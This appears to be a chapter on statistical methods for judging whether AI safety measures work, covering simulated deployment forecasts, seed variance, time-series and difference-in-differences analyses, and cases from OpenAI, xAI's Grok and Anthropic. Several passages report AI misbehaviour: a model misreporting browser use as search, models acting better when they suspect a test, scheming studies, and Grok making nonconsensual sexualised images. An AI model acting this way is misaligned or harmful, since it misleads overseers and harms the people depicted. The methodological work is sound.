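### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI has replayed ordinary conversations on a much larger scale to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For each new model, the researchers took conversations with its predecessor, generated the next response with the new model, and had an automated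 grader look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They later compared the forecast rates with the new model's rates in live use.

The comparison also included OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had drawn bad responses in the past, for nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and sexual content. Three model launches gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

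But nobody knows before a launch which rates will change that much. In the other 14 comparisons, the simulation predicted the right direction 8 times and the hard prompts did so 9 times, about as often as a coin toss. A safety measure that reduces harm by a fifth changes the rate by a factor of only 1.25, so it is one of these harder cases.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their main hypothesis before they looked at the live results: the simulation would beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), partly because many rates hardly changed. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21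 times as high.

The typical error was much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or 6.7. It also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The chat service's harmful conversations are ten times more common than that, but a replay of 200,000 conversations would still include only about 10 of them, and an unpaired comparison needs 353 to detect a fall of a fifth.

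### How large a reduction the error could hide

Suppose a company uses a simulation to forecast the rate of harm from a model with a new safety measure, then compares the forecast with the old model's live rate. If the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.5, a measure that actually cuts harm by a third will appear to have no effect. If the forecast is too low by the same factor, a measure with no effect will appear to cut harm by a third. Half of OpenAI's forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5.

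Replaying the same inputs through both the old and new models should help, because any simulation error that changes both rates by the same factor cancels when the company divides one rate by the other. Williams and colleagues list simulated rates for old and new models, so readers can check this. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the simulated harassment rate fell from 34.2 to 29.2 per 100,000, and the live rate fell from 70.4 to 56.0. The simulated rates were only about half the live rates, but the simulated reduction of 15% was close to the live reduction of 20%.

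Sexual content shows the opposite. Between the same two models, the simulated rate fell by a third while the live rate rose by two thirds. Across all 27 comparisons, the median error was a factor of about 1.55 for the new model's rate and 1.42 for the ratio between the new and old rates. Pairing therefore removed only part of the typical error, and an error of 1.42 times could still hide a 30% reduction.

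Some of the remaining difference is chance, since several of the simulated rates rest on only a few cases. Some of it may not be an error in the replay, because the change in live rates also reflects changes in what users asked and in the instructions that OpenAI gave the models. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. A replay that holds the conversations fixed could therefore estimate the new model's effect correctly and still differ from the change in live use.

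To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations are the same, any difference from the live rate must come from the simulation or from chance. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software that serves users, which they say they have since fixed. Before testing a measure, any operator can replay the current model in the same way to check whether the simulation reproduces its known rate of harm.

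Outsiders can't access recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's data, and the method correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. These estimates are informative for someone with no other data, but a 59% reduction could go undetected when the error is a factor of 2.44.

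### Users who try again and agents that use tools

Replaying logged inputs removes confounding from changes in traffic, but it also removes users' reactions to the measure. If the new model refuses a request that the old one granted, the user may rephrase it. The next message in the log is then no use, because the user wrote it in reply to the old model's response.

Williams and colleagues generate only one response per conversation, because in early experiments they found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns. That finding is reassuring for forecasts about ordinary users, but it is weaker evidence about people determined to get round a safeguard. Suppose a filter stops 80% of harmful requests in a replay, and each user would try up to five times before giving up. If the attempts are independent, 67% of users eventually succeed, so the filter stops only 33% of them. A live trial that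 randomises users would capture these retries.

AI agent sessions are harder to rerun. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one session, and the result of each depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The imitator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and results, and a read-only connection to network services. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the imitator didn't have the extra information,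 the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

This is a strong result, although GPT-5.4 was both the imitator and the basis for the judge, and another model might detect flaws that it missed. The imitator's output can also be believable but wrong. If it shows that a command deleted a file when the real system would have blocked the command, the agent's next steps will differ from those it would have taken in the real system.

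### When the model recognises a test

Some models behave better when they suspect that they are being tested, which can make a safety measure look effective when it isn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. Before safety retraining, it suspects 20% of test prompts, and its overall rate of misbehavior on them is 8.4%. Afterwards it suspects 60%, and the rate is 5.2%. The measured rate has fallen by 38%, but users see no improvement because their requests seldom look like tests.

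In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied training meant to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a review of the evidence by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), the study's counterfactual tests showed that reasoning about being evaluated caused models to take fewer covert actions. Some of the measured improvement after training may therefore be due to models' awareness of the test.

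Other evidence is mixed. The same review cites one study in which stated awareness had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight models (models anyone can download) and another in which it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

An operator can test for this by writing the first line of the model's reasoning and letting the model continue from there. The operator writes one version stating that the request is a test and another stating that it comes from a real user. In the example above, both the old and the retrained model will misbehave in 2% of cases with the test version and 10% with the real-user version, assuming that they treat the line as true. This would show that retraining changed only how often the model treats a request as a test.

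Discarding the responses in which a model mentions being tested isn't enough to rule out test awareness. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of awareness in the internal activity and written responses of six open-weight models. The internal activity partly distinguished test prompts from real conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses expressed no awareness of being tested. The two methods' results for individual prompts were barely correlated (always below 0.19). Either the models often detect a test without mentioning it, or at least one of the methods is poor.

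The effect of suspicion also depends on what the model suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. Suppressing both kinds of suspicion at once could make the model look safer or more dangerous, depending on which kind was more common.

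A model's awareness of being tested can also change for reasons unrelated to the safety measure. Two versions of the open model OLMo 3 differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the version with more training mentioned being tested about twice as often.

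Test awareness is a much smaller problem when an operator replays real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the live ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Awareness is therefore a bigger concern for an operator who uses 2,000 specially written difficult prompts than for one who replays a random sample of traffic.

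### A retrained model is a single draw

Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds, which set things like the order of the training examples, produce different models. A test on 2,000 prompts can therefore show that the retrained model is safer than the old one on prompts of that kind without showing how much of the improvement came from the new training method and how much from a lucky run.

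Chance differences between training runs can be substantial. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small models further on harmless questions and answers, five times for each combination of model and data, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the combination with the largest gap, the model from one run fulfilled 73% of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%, though some of that gap came from randomness in generating the responses.

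That is a difference of about 40 requests. If 70 requests improved and 30 worsened, the paired test would give a z of 4, and an operator who had applied a safety measure to the better model would credit the measure with the improvement. Large effects can still be distinguished from this variation. In the same experiment, the extra training made models substantially more harmful than the originals for every combination of model and data.

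*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much random seeds matter across 150 small models with the same kind of safety training. About half of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests came from differences in their original training data. The other half came from seeds, with those used in the original training contributing more than those used in the safety training. These shares are imprecise, with an interval from 12% to 70% for the data's share.

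In the operator's test, harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points, from 10% to 7%, with a standard error of 0.67 points from the paired test. Suppose that repeating a training run with a new seed typically moves the rate by 1 point. To find out whether the safety training works, the operator should compare a model that had it with one retrained in the same way without it. Both are single draws, so the standard error becomes √(0.67² + 1² + 1²), or 1.57, and z drops from 4.5 to 1.9:

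| Training runs per method | Prompts | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.57 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1.43 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.92 | 3.3 |

Training five models with each method helps a great deal more than testing ten times as many prompts, which barely helps because results vary between training runs. This variation matters most to a company that wants to use the same training on its next model. A company choosing between two finished models can rely on the paired test, because it will deploy one of those models rather than train another. The problem also doesn't arise when a company adds a filter without retraining the model.

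Few researchers repeat their training runs, mainly because of the cost. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of training meant to make models behave well in new situations, used one seed for most of its comparisons. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, generated responses five times from the same trained model, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for repeating the training. Outside safety research, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually report.

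It costs less to repeat only the safety training, starting each time from the same base model. This shows how much the effect varies by chance in that stage, but it leaves out variation from the original training, which Chang and colleagues estimated to be larger. An operator who plans to build the next model from scratch should therefore expect the effect to vary more than it did across the repeated runs.

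## Before-and-after comparisons

A law or usage rule applies to everybody at once, so an operator often can't randomise it, and replaying stored conversations doesn't show how people would have behaved under it. The operator can still compare outcomes before and after the measure, using only the service's own records. But those records are a poor guide to what would have happened without the measure if the operator introduced it because of a bad number in them.

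### The week after a bad week

The chat service's operator launched its filter after a week with 140 harmful conversations. The weekly count averages 100, so if the weeks are independent, the best forecast for the following week is 100. The operator should expect the count to fall by 29% even if the filter does nothing. If neighbouring weeks have an autocorrelation of 0.5, half of the 40 extra conversations tend to carry over, so the forecast is 120 and a useless filter would appear to reduce harmful conversations by 14%.

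This regression to the mean happens because the operator chose the week for its high count. A count of 140 is usually due partly to bad luck, and the next week's luck is usually better. If the weeks are independent and an operator tries something new after every count of 130 or more, the count will drop the following week about 97% of the time, even if none of the changes works. Connecticut's crackdown on speeding likewise followed a record year for traffic deaths.

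Comparing longer periods only partly solves the problem. The table gives the expected results for a filter that does nothing and goes live right after the week of 140:

| Comparison | Independent weeks | Autocorrelation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The week of 140 and the next week | 140 to 100 (−29%) | 140 to 120 (−14%) |
| Four weeks ending with the week of 140, and the next four | 110 to 100 (−9%) | 119 to 109 (−8%) |
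| Four weeks before the week of 140, and the four after it | 100 to 100 (0%) | 109 to 109 (0%) |
| The year before the week of 140, and the four weeks after it | 100 to 100 (0%) | 101 to 109 (+9%) |

Leaving out the week that triggered the decision removes the bias only when the weeks are independent. If they are autocorrelated, the weeks just before and after the peak are high too. Comparing the four weeks before with the four weeks after cancels the bias, because both periods are equally affected, but such a short comparison can detect only large effects. A year-long baseline gives a more precise estimate, but it consists mostly of ordinary weeks, while the weeks after the launch include the end of a bad spell. As a result, a useless filter seems to increase harm by 9%. The operator can keep the long baseline and avoid this error by also leaving out the first four weeks after the launch,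 because by the fifth week the bad spell adds only about one harmful conversation to the expected count.

A start date chosen independently of the count is better still. If the operator launches new filters on the first Monday of each quarter, the weeks before a launch are no worse than any others. A date set by law also works, unless legislators were reacting to a recent scandal and the law took effect soon afterwards.

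An operator who couldn't wait can look up how the count changed after earlier bad weeks. Two years of records would contain about seven weeks with a count of 130 or more. If the count fell by about 40 after those weeks with no new filter, a fall of 40 after the latest bad week is no evidence that the filter works.

### Projecting the earlier trend

An interrupted time series takes account of a trend that was already under way. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard method, which fits one line to the period before the measure and lets the line jump and change slope when the measure begins. This is called segmented regression:

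Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × Xₜ + β₃ × (t − T₀) × Xₜ + eₜ

Here Yₜ is the count in week t, T₀ is the week of the launch, and Xₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The other terms have these meanings:

- β₀ is the level at the start of the record.
- β₁ is the weekly trend before the launch.
- β₂ is the immediate jump at the launch.
- β₃ is the change in the weekly trend after the launch.
- eₜ is the random deviation of week t from the line.

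The counterfactual is the pre-launch trend, β₀ + β₁ × t, continued past the launch. The effect k weeks after the launch is β₂ + β₃ × k.

Suppose the count of harmful conversations starts at 126 and falls by 0.5 a week, reaching 100 when the filter launches in week 52. The filter lowers the count by 15 immediately and by a further 0.5 each week as engineers improve it. Twelve weeks after the launch, the count would have been 94 on the old trend, but it is actually 73 on average. The effect is −15 − 0.5 × 12 = −21.

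The tutorial originally printed the last term with t in place of (t − T₀). Lopez Bernal and colleagues replaced that version in a *Corrigendum* (2020) because it could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients. In the example, the original version would fit the same lines but give β₂ as +11 instead of −15, because β₂ would measure the gap between the two lines at the start of the record, a year before the filter existed. An analyst who read β₂ as the immediate effect would conclude that the filter had added 11 harmful conversations a week.

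Lopez Bernal and colleagues say the analyst should decide before seeing the results whether to expect a jump, a change of slope or both, and whether to expect a delay. Choosing the shape that best fits the data makes the analyst more likely to mistake random movement for an effect. A filter should produce a jump. A measure that works by changing habits, such as a warning about risky uses, would more plausibly change the slope.

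One worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. The outcome is monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with 36 months of data before the ban and 23 after. Earlier research suggested that the acute effects of smoke disappear soon after exposure ends, so the analysis assumed an immediate change in level and no change in slope. Admissions fell by about 11%, with a confidence interval of 5% to 16% after adjustment for seasons and overdispersion.

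A new diagnostic test had been spreading through Italy since 2000, which could have changed the number of coronary events that doctors recorded. The trend line can account for a gradual change like this, but it could not have accounted for a national healthy-eating campaign if one had started in the same month as the ban.

Estimating a trend makes the result less precise. With 16 independent weeks on each side of the launch, the operator's plan can detect a fall of 20% if there is no trend. If the analysis must also estimate a trend, the standard error doubles and the smallest detectable fall rises to 40%, because a sudden drop in the middle of a short series looks much like a steady decline. A year of baseline data lowers that threshold to about 24%, provided that the filter changes only the level.

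The projected line also becomes less certain the further it extends. Its standard error 16 weeks after the launch is about 26 harmful conversations a week with 16 weeks of baseline, and about 8 with a year of baseline. But these figures assume that the trend is a straight line. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that more history doesn't help if earlier trends have changed substantially, and recommend plotting and inspecting the baseline. For an AI service, records from before a major new model may be of little use.

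### Seasons, neighbouring weeks and gradual launches

Suppose many of the chat service's users are students, and the service has 110 harmful conversations a week in term time and 80 in the summer holidays. A filter launched at the end of June would appear to reduce harm by 27% even if it had no effect. An analyst can model the seasonal pattern with a separate term for each month or a smooth wave that repeats every year, but needs several years of data to estimate it well. If the data cover only one summer, and the filter was in place throughout it, no calculation can separate the filter's effect from that of the holidays.

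Ordinary regression ignores autocorrelation, so its standard errors are usually too small. Several methods correct for this, but they can give different results. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) applied six methods to 190 published series, mostly from public health. Switching from one method to another changed whether the result was statistically significant in 4–25% of the series, depending on the pair of methods.

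In 20% of the series, one common method found a statistically significant immediate jump and a more cautious method did not. The reverse happened in 1%. An analyst who tried both and kept the more striking result would therefore report many more effects than one who used only the cautious method. Turner and colleagues recommend choosing the method in advance and not relying on statistical significance alone.

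Autocorrelation is especially hard to estimate from a short series. Half of the series had 41 points or fewer. In series with fewer than about 12 points, the methods tended to estimate a negative autocorrelation. If the true value is positive, a negative estimate makes the confidence interval too narrow, so an analyst with a dozen weeks of data should try several plausible values for the autocorrelation instead of trusting the estimate.

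A gradual launch needs separate treatment. Suppose the filter reaches another quarter of users each week and removes 20 harmful conversations a week once everyone has it. In the first four weeks it removes 5, 10, 15 and 20, an average of 12.5 a week. Treating those weeks as the "after" period would understate the full effect by more than a third. Fitting a line to them would show the effect growing by 5 a week, which might lead an analyst to expect it to keep growing.

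Turner and colleagues fitted a separate segment of the line to such transition periods and ignored it when they calculated the effect. The operator should take the transition's start and end dates from the engineers' release records, because if it sets them after looking at the counts, it can leave out any week that makes the filter look bad. If a rule is announced in advance, the transition may need to start earlier, since some users will change their behaviour before the rule takes effect.

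### False start dates

An operator can test a before-and-after analysis of a safety filter by rerunning it as if the filter had launched on a date when nothing happened. If the analysis still shows an "effect", something other than the filter must have produced it.

Suppose the count fell by 28 between the four weeks before the launch and the four weeks after it. Three years of earlier records provide 19 separate eight-week periods, each with a false launch date in the middle. If the count also fell by 28 or more at five of those dates, the fall at the real date is not unusual. If the real fall is the largest of all 20, there was a 1 in 20 chance of that happening without any effect. This calculation doesn't require the counts to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

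The comparison is fair only if the operator chose the real and false dates in the same way. If the operator launched the filter after a bad week, the false dates should also follow earlier bad weeks, so that regression to the mean affects them as it does the real date.

Repeating the analysis with false start dates also shows whether trends or seasonal changes produce apparent effects, but it can't reveal a one-off event that coincided with the real launch. Finding such events requires a record of everything else that changed, and deployed systems tend to change in several ways at once.

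### Grok's image restrictions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking the account in large numbers to undress people in photographs, and it posted the resulting images in public. xAI restricted the feature twice in the following weeks. The European non-profit AI Forensics reported in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 53% of the images it sampled from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%.

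| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | First sample: 53% of images show minimal attire |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 13–14 January | Second sample: below 10% |
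| 14 January | X announces a technical block on editing images of real people in revealing clothing |

Chance can't explain a fall this large. The first sample, described in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), contained 20,000 images requested by 8,500 users. An AI model classified them, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Even if the second sample had contained only 100 images, the margin of error for its share would have been about 6 percentage points.

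It is much harder to say which restriction caused the fall. X announced the technical block on 14 January, when AI Forensics was already collecting its second sample. X said it had already implemented the block, so it may have gone live some days earlier. AI Forensics takes the fall as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards, but the timing alone doesn't show that the block caused it.

Limiting the tool to paying users changed who was using it. According to AI Forensics, verified users requested 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. For this change alone to explain why the share of images showing minimal attire fell from 53% to 10%, the share before the limit would have had to be 10% among verified users and 65% among everyone else. A gap that wide is possible but seems unlikely. AI Forensics could check by calculating the share for verified users alone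 in both periods, although that group may also have changed if some people subscribed to keep making such images.

Users' requests may also have changed. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts of 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. A sample drawn evenly from the images posted between 25 December and 1 January could therefore come mainly from the last two days, at the start of a craze that might have faded on its own. Musk also warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and Kapoor (2026) describes growing pressure from several governments in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The warning and the pressure could each have discouraged users.

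The best evidence that the technical block had an effect comes from Conger and colleagues, who found that Grok largely ignored requests to dress women in bikinis after the announcement. A change in the users or their interests would not explain this. But Grok still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A count of "minimal attire" might miss some of these, so the measured fall could be larger than the reduction in unwanted images.

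Two samples almost two weeks apart can't show when the share fell, and daily figures would have helped separate the causes. Grok's posts on X were public and dated, so a researcher could have classified 200 of them for each day, enough to estimate the daily share with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A drop on 9 January would have pointed to the limit on who could use the tool, while a later drop would have pointed to the block.

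A share also doesn't show how many images there were. If half of the images showed minimal attire during the surge, Grok was posting about 245,000 such images a day. Suppose that afterwards it returned to its pre-surge total of about 35,000 images a day, and 10% showed minimal attire. The share would have fallen by about 80%, but the number of such images would have fallen by almost 99%. Conger and colleagues report that the limit to paying users reduced the number of images significantly, so the change in the share probably understates the improvement on X.

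The evidence is weaker for Grok as a whole. Neither restriction covered Grok's own website or app. The app had allowed nudity since August 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that it still generated images without a subscription after X began to require one. AI Forensics later analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it far more explicit than the images on X. It gives no comparable figure from before the restrictions, so the analysis doesn't show how many users moved from X to the app.

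Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes a smaller test of the chatbot itself. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. Reuters said it could not tell whether the fall reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. If the requests were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. They probably weren't, since the reporters sometimes made several requests about the same photograph, and this would make such a difference more likely to occur by chance.

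### Three faults in the same month

Unintended changes can also coincide with a measure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes worse answers from the company's Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three separate faults that overlapped. On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On 25 August, the company deployed a faulty configuration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A change to the way the models choose words, deployed on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), triggered a hidden fault in other software.

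The routing fault initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers changed how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with such a routine change. It fixed the routing on 4 September and reversed the other two changes between 2 and 12 September.

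Suppose Anthropic had introduced a new safety filter on 29 August. Anyone comparing complaints before and after the launch would have blamed the filter for the jump. If Anthropic had launched it on 2 September instead, they would have credited the filter with the effect of the repairs. A long baseline would not have prevented either mistake, because the confounding change happened on the same day as the launch.

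Anthropic says it relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations", which did not capture the problems users were reporting. A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect in an average. Suppose 10% of answers normally contain a mistake, but 20% do when the request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises from 10% to 10.08%, and detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 2.2 million answers from each period. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 11.6%, and about 5,500 answers from each period are enough.

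Anthropic separated the faults by comparing their symptoms and the models and platforms they affected. The stray characters, for example, appeared only in certain models on Anthropic's own platform. An operator can check a safety measure the same way. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons should reduce answers containing those instructions but not other harmful answers. If every category of harmful answer falls equally, something else is probably responsible.

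Reversing changes one at a time provides further evidence, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues list withdrawing a measure as one way to strengthen an interrupted time series. If harm fell when the operator introduced a filter, rises when the operator switches it off, and falls again when the operator switches it back on, coincidence would have to explain all three changes. The objection to withholding a protective measure applies here too, so this method best suits a filter of doubtful value or a short interruption.

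### A company's order to double its output

An organisation that makes a new rule often changes much else in the following months, which makes the rule's effect hard to isolate. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by how many pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The order was meant to raise productivity, but a company-wide safety rule would present the same problem.

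A simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of the order. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many, but output rose by only about 10% at the date of the order. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools, regardless of the date, and kept growing as they used the tools more.

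The order applied to everyone from the same date, so He and colleagues say they can't separate its direct effect from that of any other company-wide change at the time. Around then, the company introduced Claude Code, which quickly became its main coding tool. Three new versions of the underlying models followed over the next eight months. The order may still have had a large effect by persuading people to try the tools, but the jump at its start date doesn't measure that effect.

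He and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of adopting AI instead of the effect of the order. They compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and used the developer's coworkers to estimate changes that affected everyone. After adjusting for each calendar month separately, they estimated that developers who used AI produced 1.46 times as much at the level of use reached in April 2026. The raw figure of 2.09 is higher because it also includes whatever raised output across the company. But the monthly adjustments may remove too much if AI caused part of that company-wide rise.

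Estimates of the average increase after adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the method, and those at the low end were not statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

An official target can also change what a count means, since engineers could complete more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones. He and colleagues found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, which the count would not show. They found no sudden rise in reversed changes or follow-up repairs, though these measures would miss slower damage to quality. A company that imposed a safety rule would likewise need to track harms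 the rule did not target.

He and colleagues also tested whether each new model had raised output by adding a made-up release in August 2025, a month with no real one. The made-up release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Output was rising throughout the period, so almost any date would have seemed to mark an improvement. He and colleagues doubt that records of which model each developer used, and when, would settle the question, because developers were also using the tools more heavily as they switched.

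## Comparison groups and synthetic controls

The study of the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output had no comparison company. A company with the same new models but no such order would have shown how much of the rise in output to expect anyway. An operator can make this kind of comparison whenever a safety measure reaches only some countries, customers or products. The change among those without the measure provides an estimate of the change that would have happened regardless.

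### Subtracting another group's change

Suppose a new law obliges the chat service to switch on its filter in Norway but not in Sweden. Norway's rate of harmful conversations averages 50 per million in the twelve weeks before the law and 42 in the twelve weeks after. Sweden's rises from 40 to 44. The difference-in-differences estimate is

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

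which here is (42 − 50) − (44 − 40), or −12. The counterfactual for Norway is its old rate plus Sweden's rise, 54, so the filter removed 12 out of 54, or 22%. Norway had more harm than Sweden to begin with, but that doesn't matter, because a permanent difference between the countries drops out. So does any event that raises both rates by the same amount.

A well-known early use is David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of New Jersey's minimum wage, which rose in April 1992 while neighbouring Pennsylvania's did not. Between February and November, the average number of full-time jobs per fast-food restaurant rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. The difference between these changes gives an estimated gain of 2.75 jobs per restaurant. Almost four fifths of that comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends heavily on whether New Jersey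 would have had the same fall without the increase in its minimum wage.

The parallel-trends assumption is that, without the measure, the average outcome in the treated group would have changed by the same amount as in the untreated group. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) call this assumption "very restrictive" in the simple case of two groups and two periods.

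What counts as "the same amount" also depends on the scale. Suppose Sweden's rate had gone from 10 to 15 and Norway's from 50 to 60. An analyst who subtracted amounts would get a counterfactual of 55 and conclude that the filter added 5 harmful conversations per million. An analyst who compared percentages would get a counterfactual of 75, since Sweden's rate rose by half, and conclude that the filter removed 15. Trends that are parallel on one scale generally aren't parallel on the other. Picking a comparison country with a similar starting rate reduces the problem. In the original example, the two methods give counterfactuals of 54 and 55.

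### What similar past trends leave open

Analysts usually defend the assumption by showing that the two groups moved together before the measure. This check is useful because groups that were already moving apart will probably continue to. But the assumption is about what would have happened afterwards without the measure, which earlier data can't show. Norway's parliament may have acted because of a scandal, and the same scandal may have led parents and schools to restrict the chatbot. In that case, the two countries' outcomes could diverge in the week of the law for a reason unrelated to the filter, even after years of moving in parallel.

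The check can also miss a divergence that was already there. Suppose Norway's rate had been drifting down relative to Sweden's by 1 per million each week, and the gap between the two rates also varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 10. Over two consecutive twelve-week periods, the drift alone produces a false effect of −12, as large as the whole estimate above. That is almost three standard errors from zero, so it would usually look significant. A test for diverging trends in the twelve weeks before the law would detect the drift only about one time in five. It is therefore more useful to work out how large a drift could have gone undetected in the earlier data, and whether it would explain the result, than to report that the trends "did not differ significantly".

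If the filter targets only instructions for violence, it sometimes helps to repeat the calculation for a kind of harm the filter does not target. Suppose that other harm fell by 5 in Norway relative to Sweden. Something besides the filter was then lowering harm in Norway, and subtracting the 5 leaves an effect of −7. The analyst must now assume that this other influence would have changed both kinds of harm equally.

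### Laws that never existed

A weekly record for twenty countries soon contains thousands of observations, which a standard regression wrongly treats as independent. Bertrand and colleagues tested how misleading this can be by estimating the effect of an imaginary law on the wages of American women in 50 states from 1979 to 1999. In each of hundreds of runs, they picked 25 states and a starting year at random. A sound test at the 5% level should have given a false positive in about 5% of the runs, but the usual test gave one in up to 45%.

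The cause was autocorrelation. A state whose wages were above its norm in one year tended to stay above it the next (the correlation was 0.51), and a law, once passed, stays in force. Several years of above-normal wages after an imaginary law therefore looked like repeated confirmation that it worked. When Bertrand and colleagues made the imaginary laws switch on and off in random years, the false-positive rate fell to 5%. Shorter records also lowered the rate, to 15% with seven years of data and 8% with five.

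The false effects averaged about 2% of wages, which an economist could easily have believed. Bertrand and colleagues found 92 difference-in-differences papers in six journals. Sixty-five of them could have had this problem, and only five had tried to correct for it.

The number of states made little difference to the uncorrected false-positive rate. It mattered a great deal for the remedies, as these results from their simulations show:

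| Method | False positives, 50 states | False positives, 10 states | False positives, 6 states | Detects a true 2% effect, 50 states | Detects a true 2% effect, 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49.0% | 44.3% | 38.3% | 66.3% | 51.0% |
| Average each state's years into one "before" and one "after" | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 16.3% | 6.5% |
| Allow for any correlation over time within a state | 6.3% | 8.0% | 11.5% | 26.8% | 12.0% |
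| Resample whole states at random (block bootstrap) | 6.5% | 22.5% | 43.5% | 26.0% | 25.0% |

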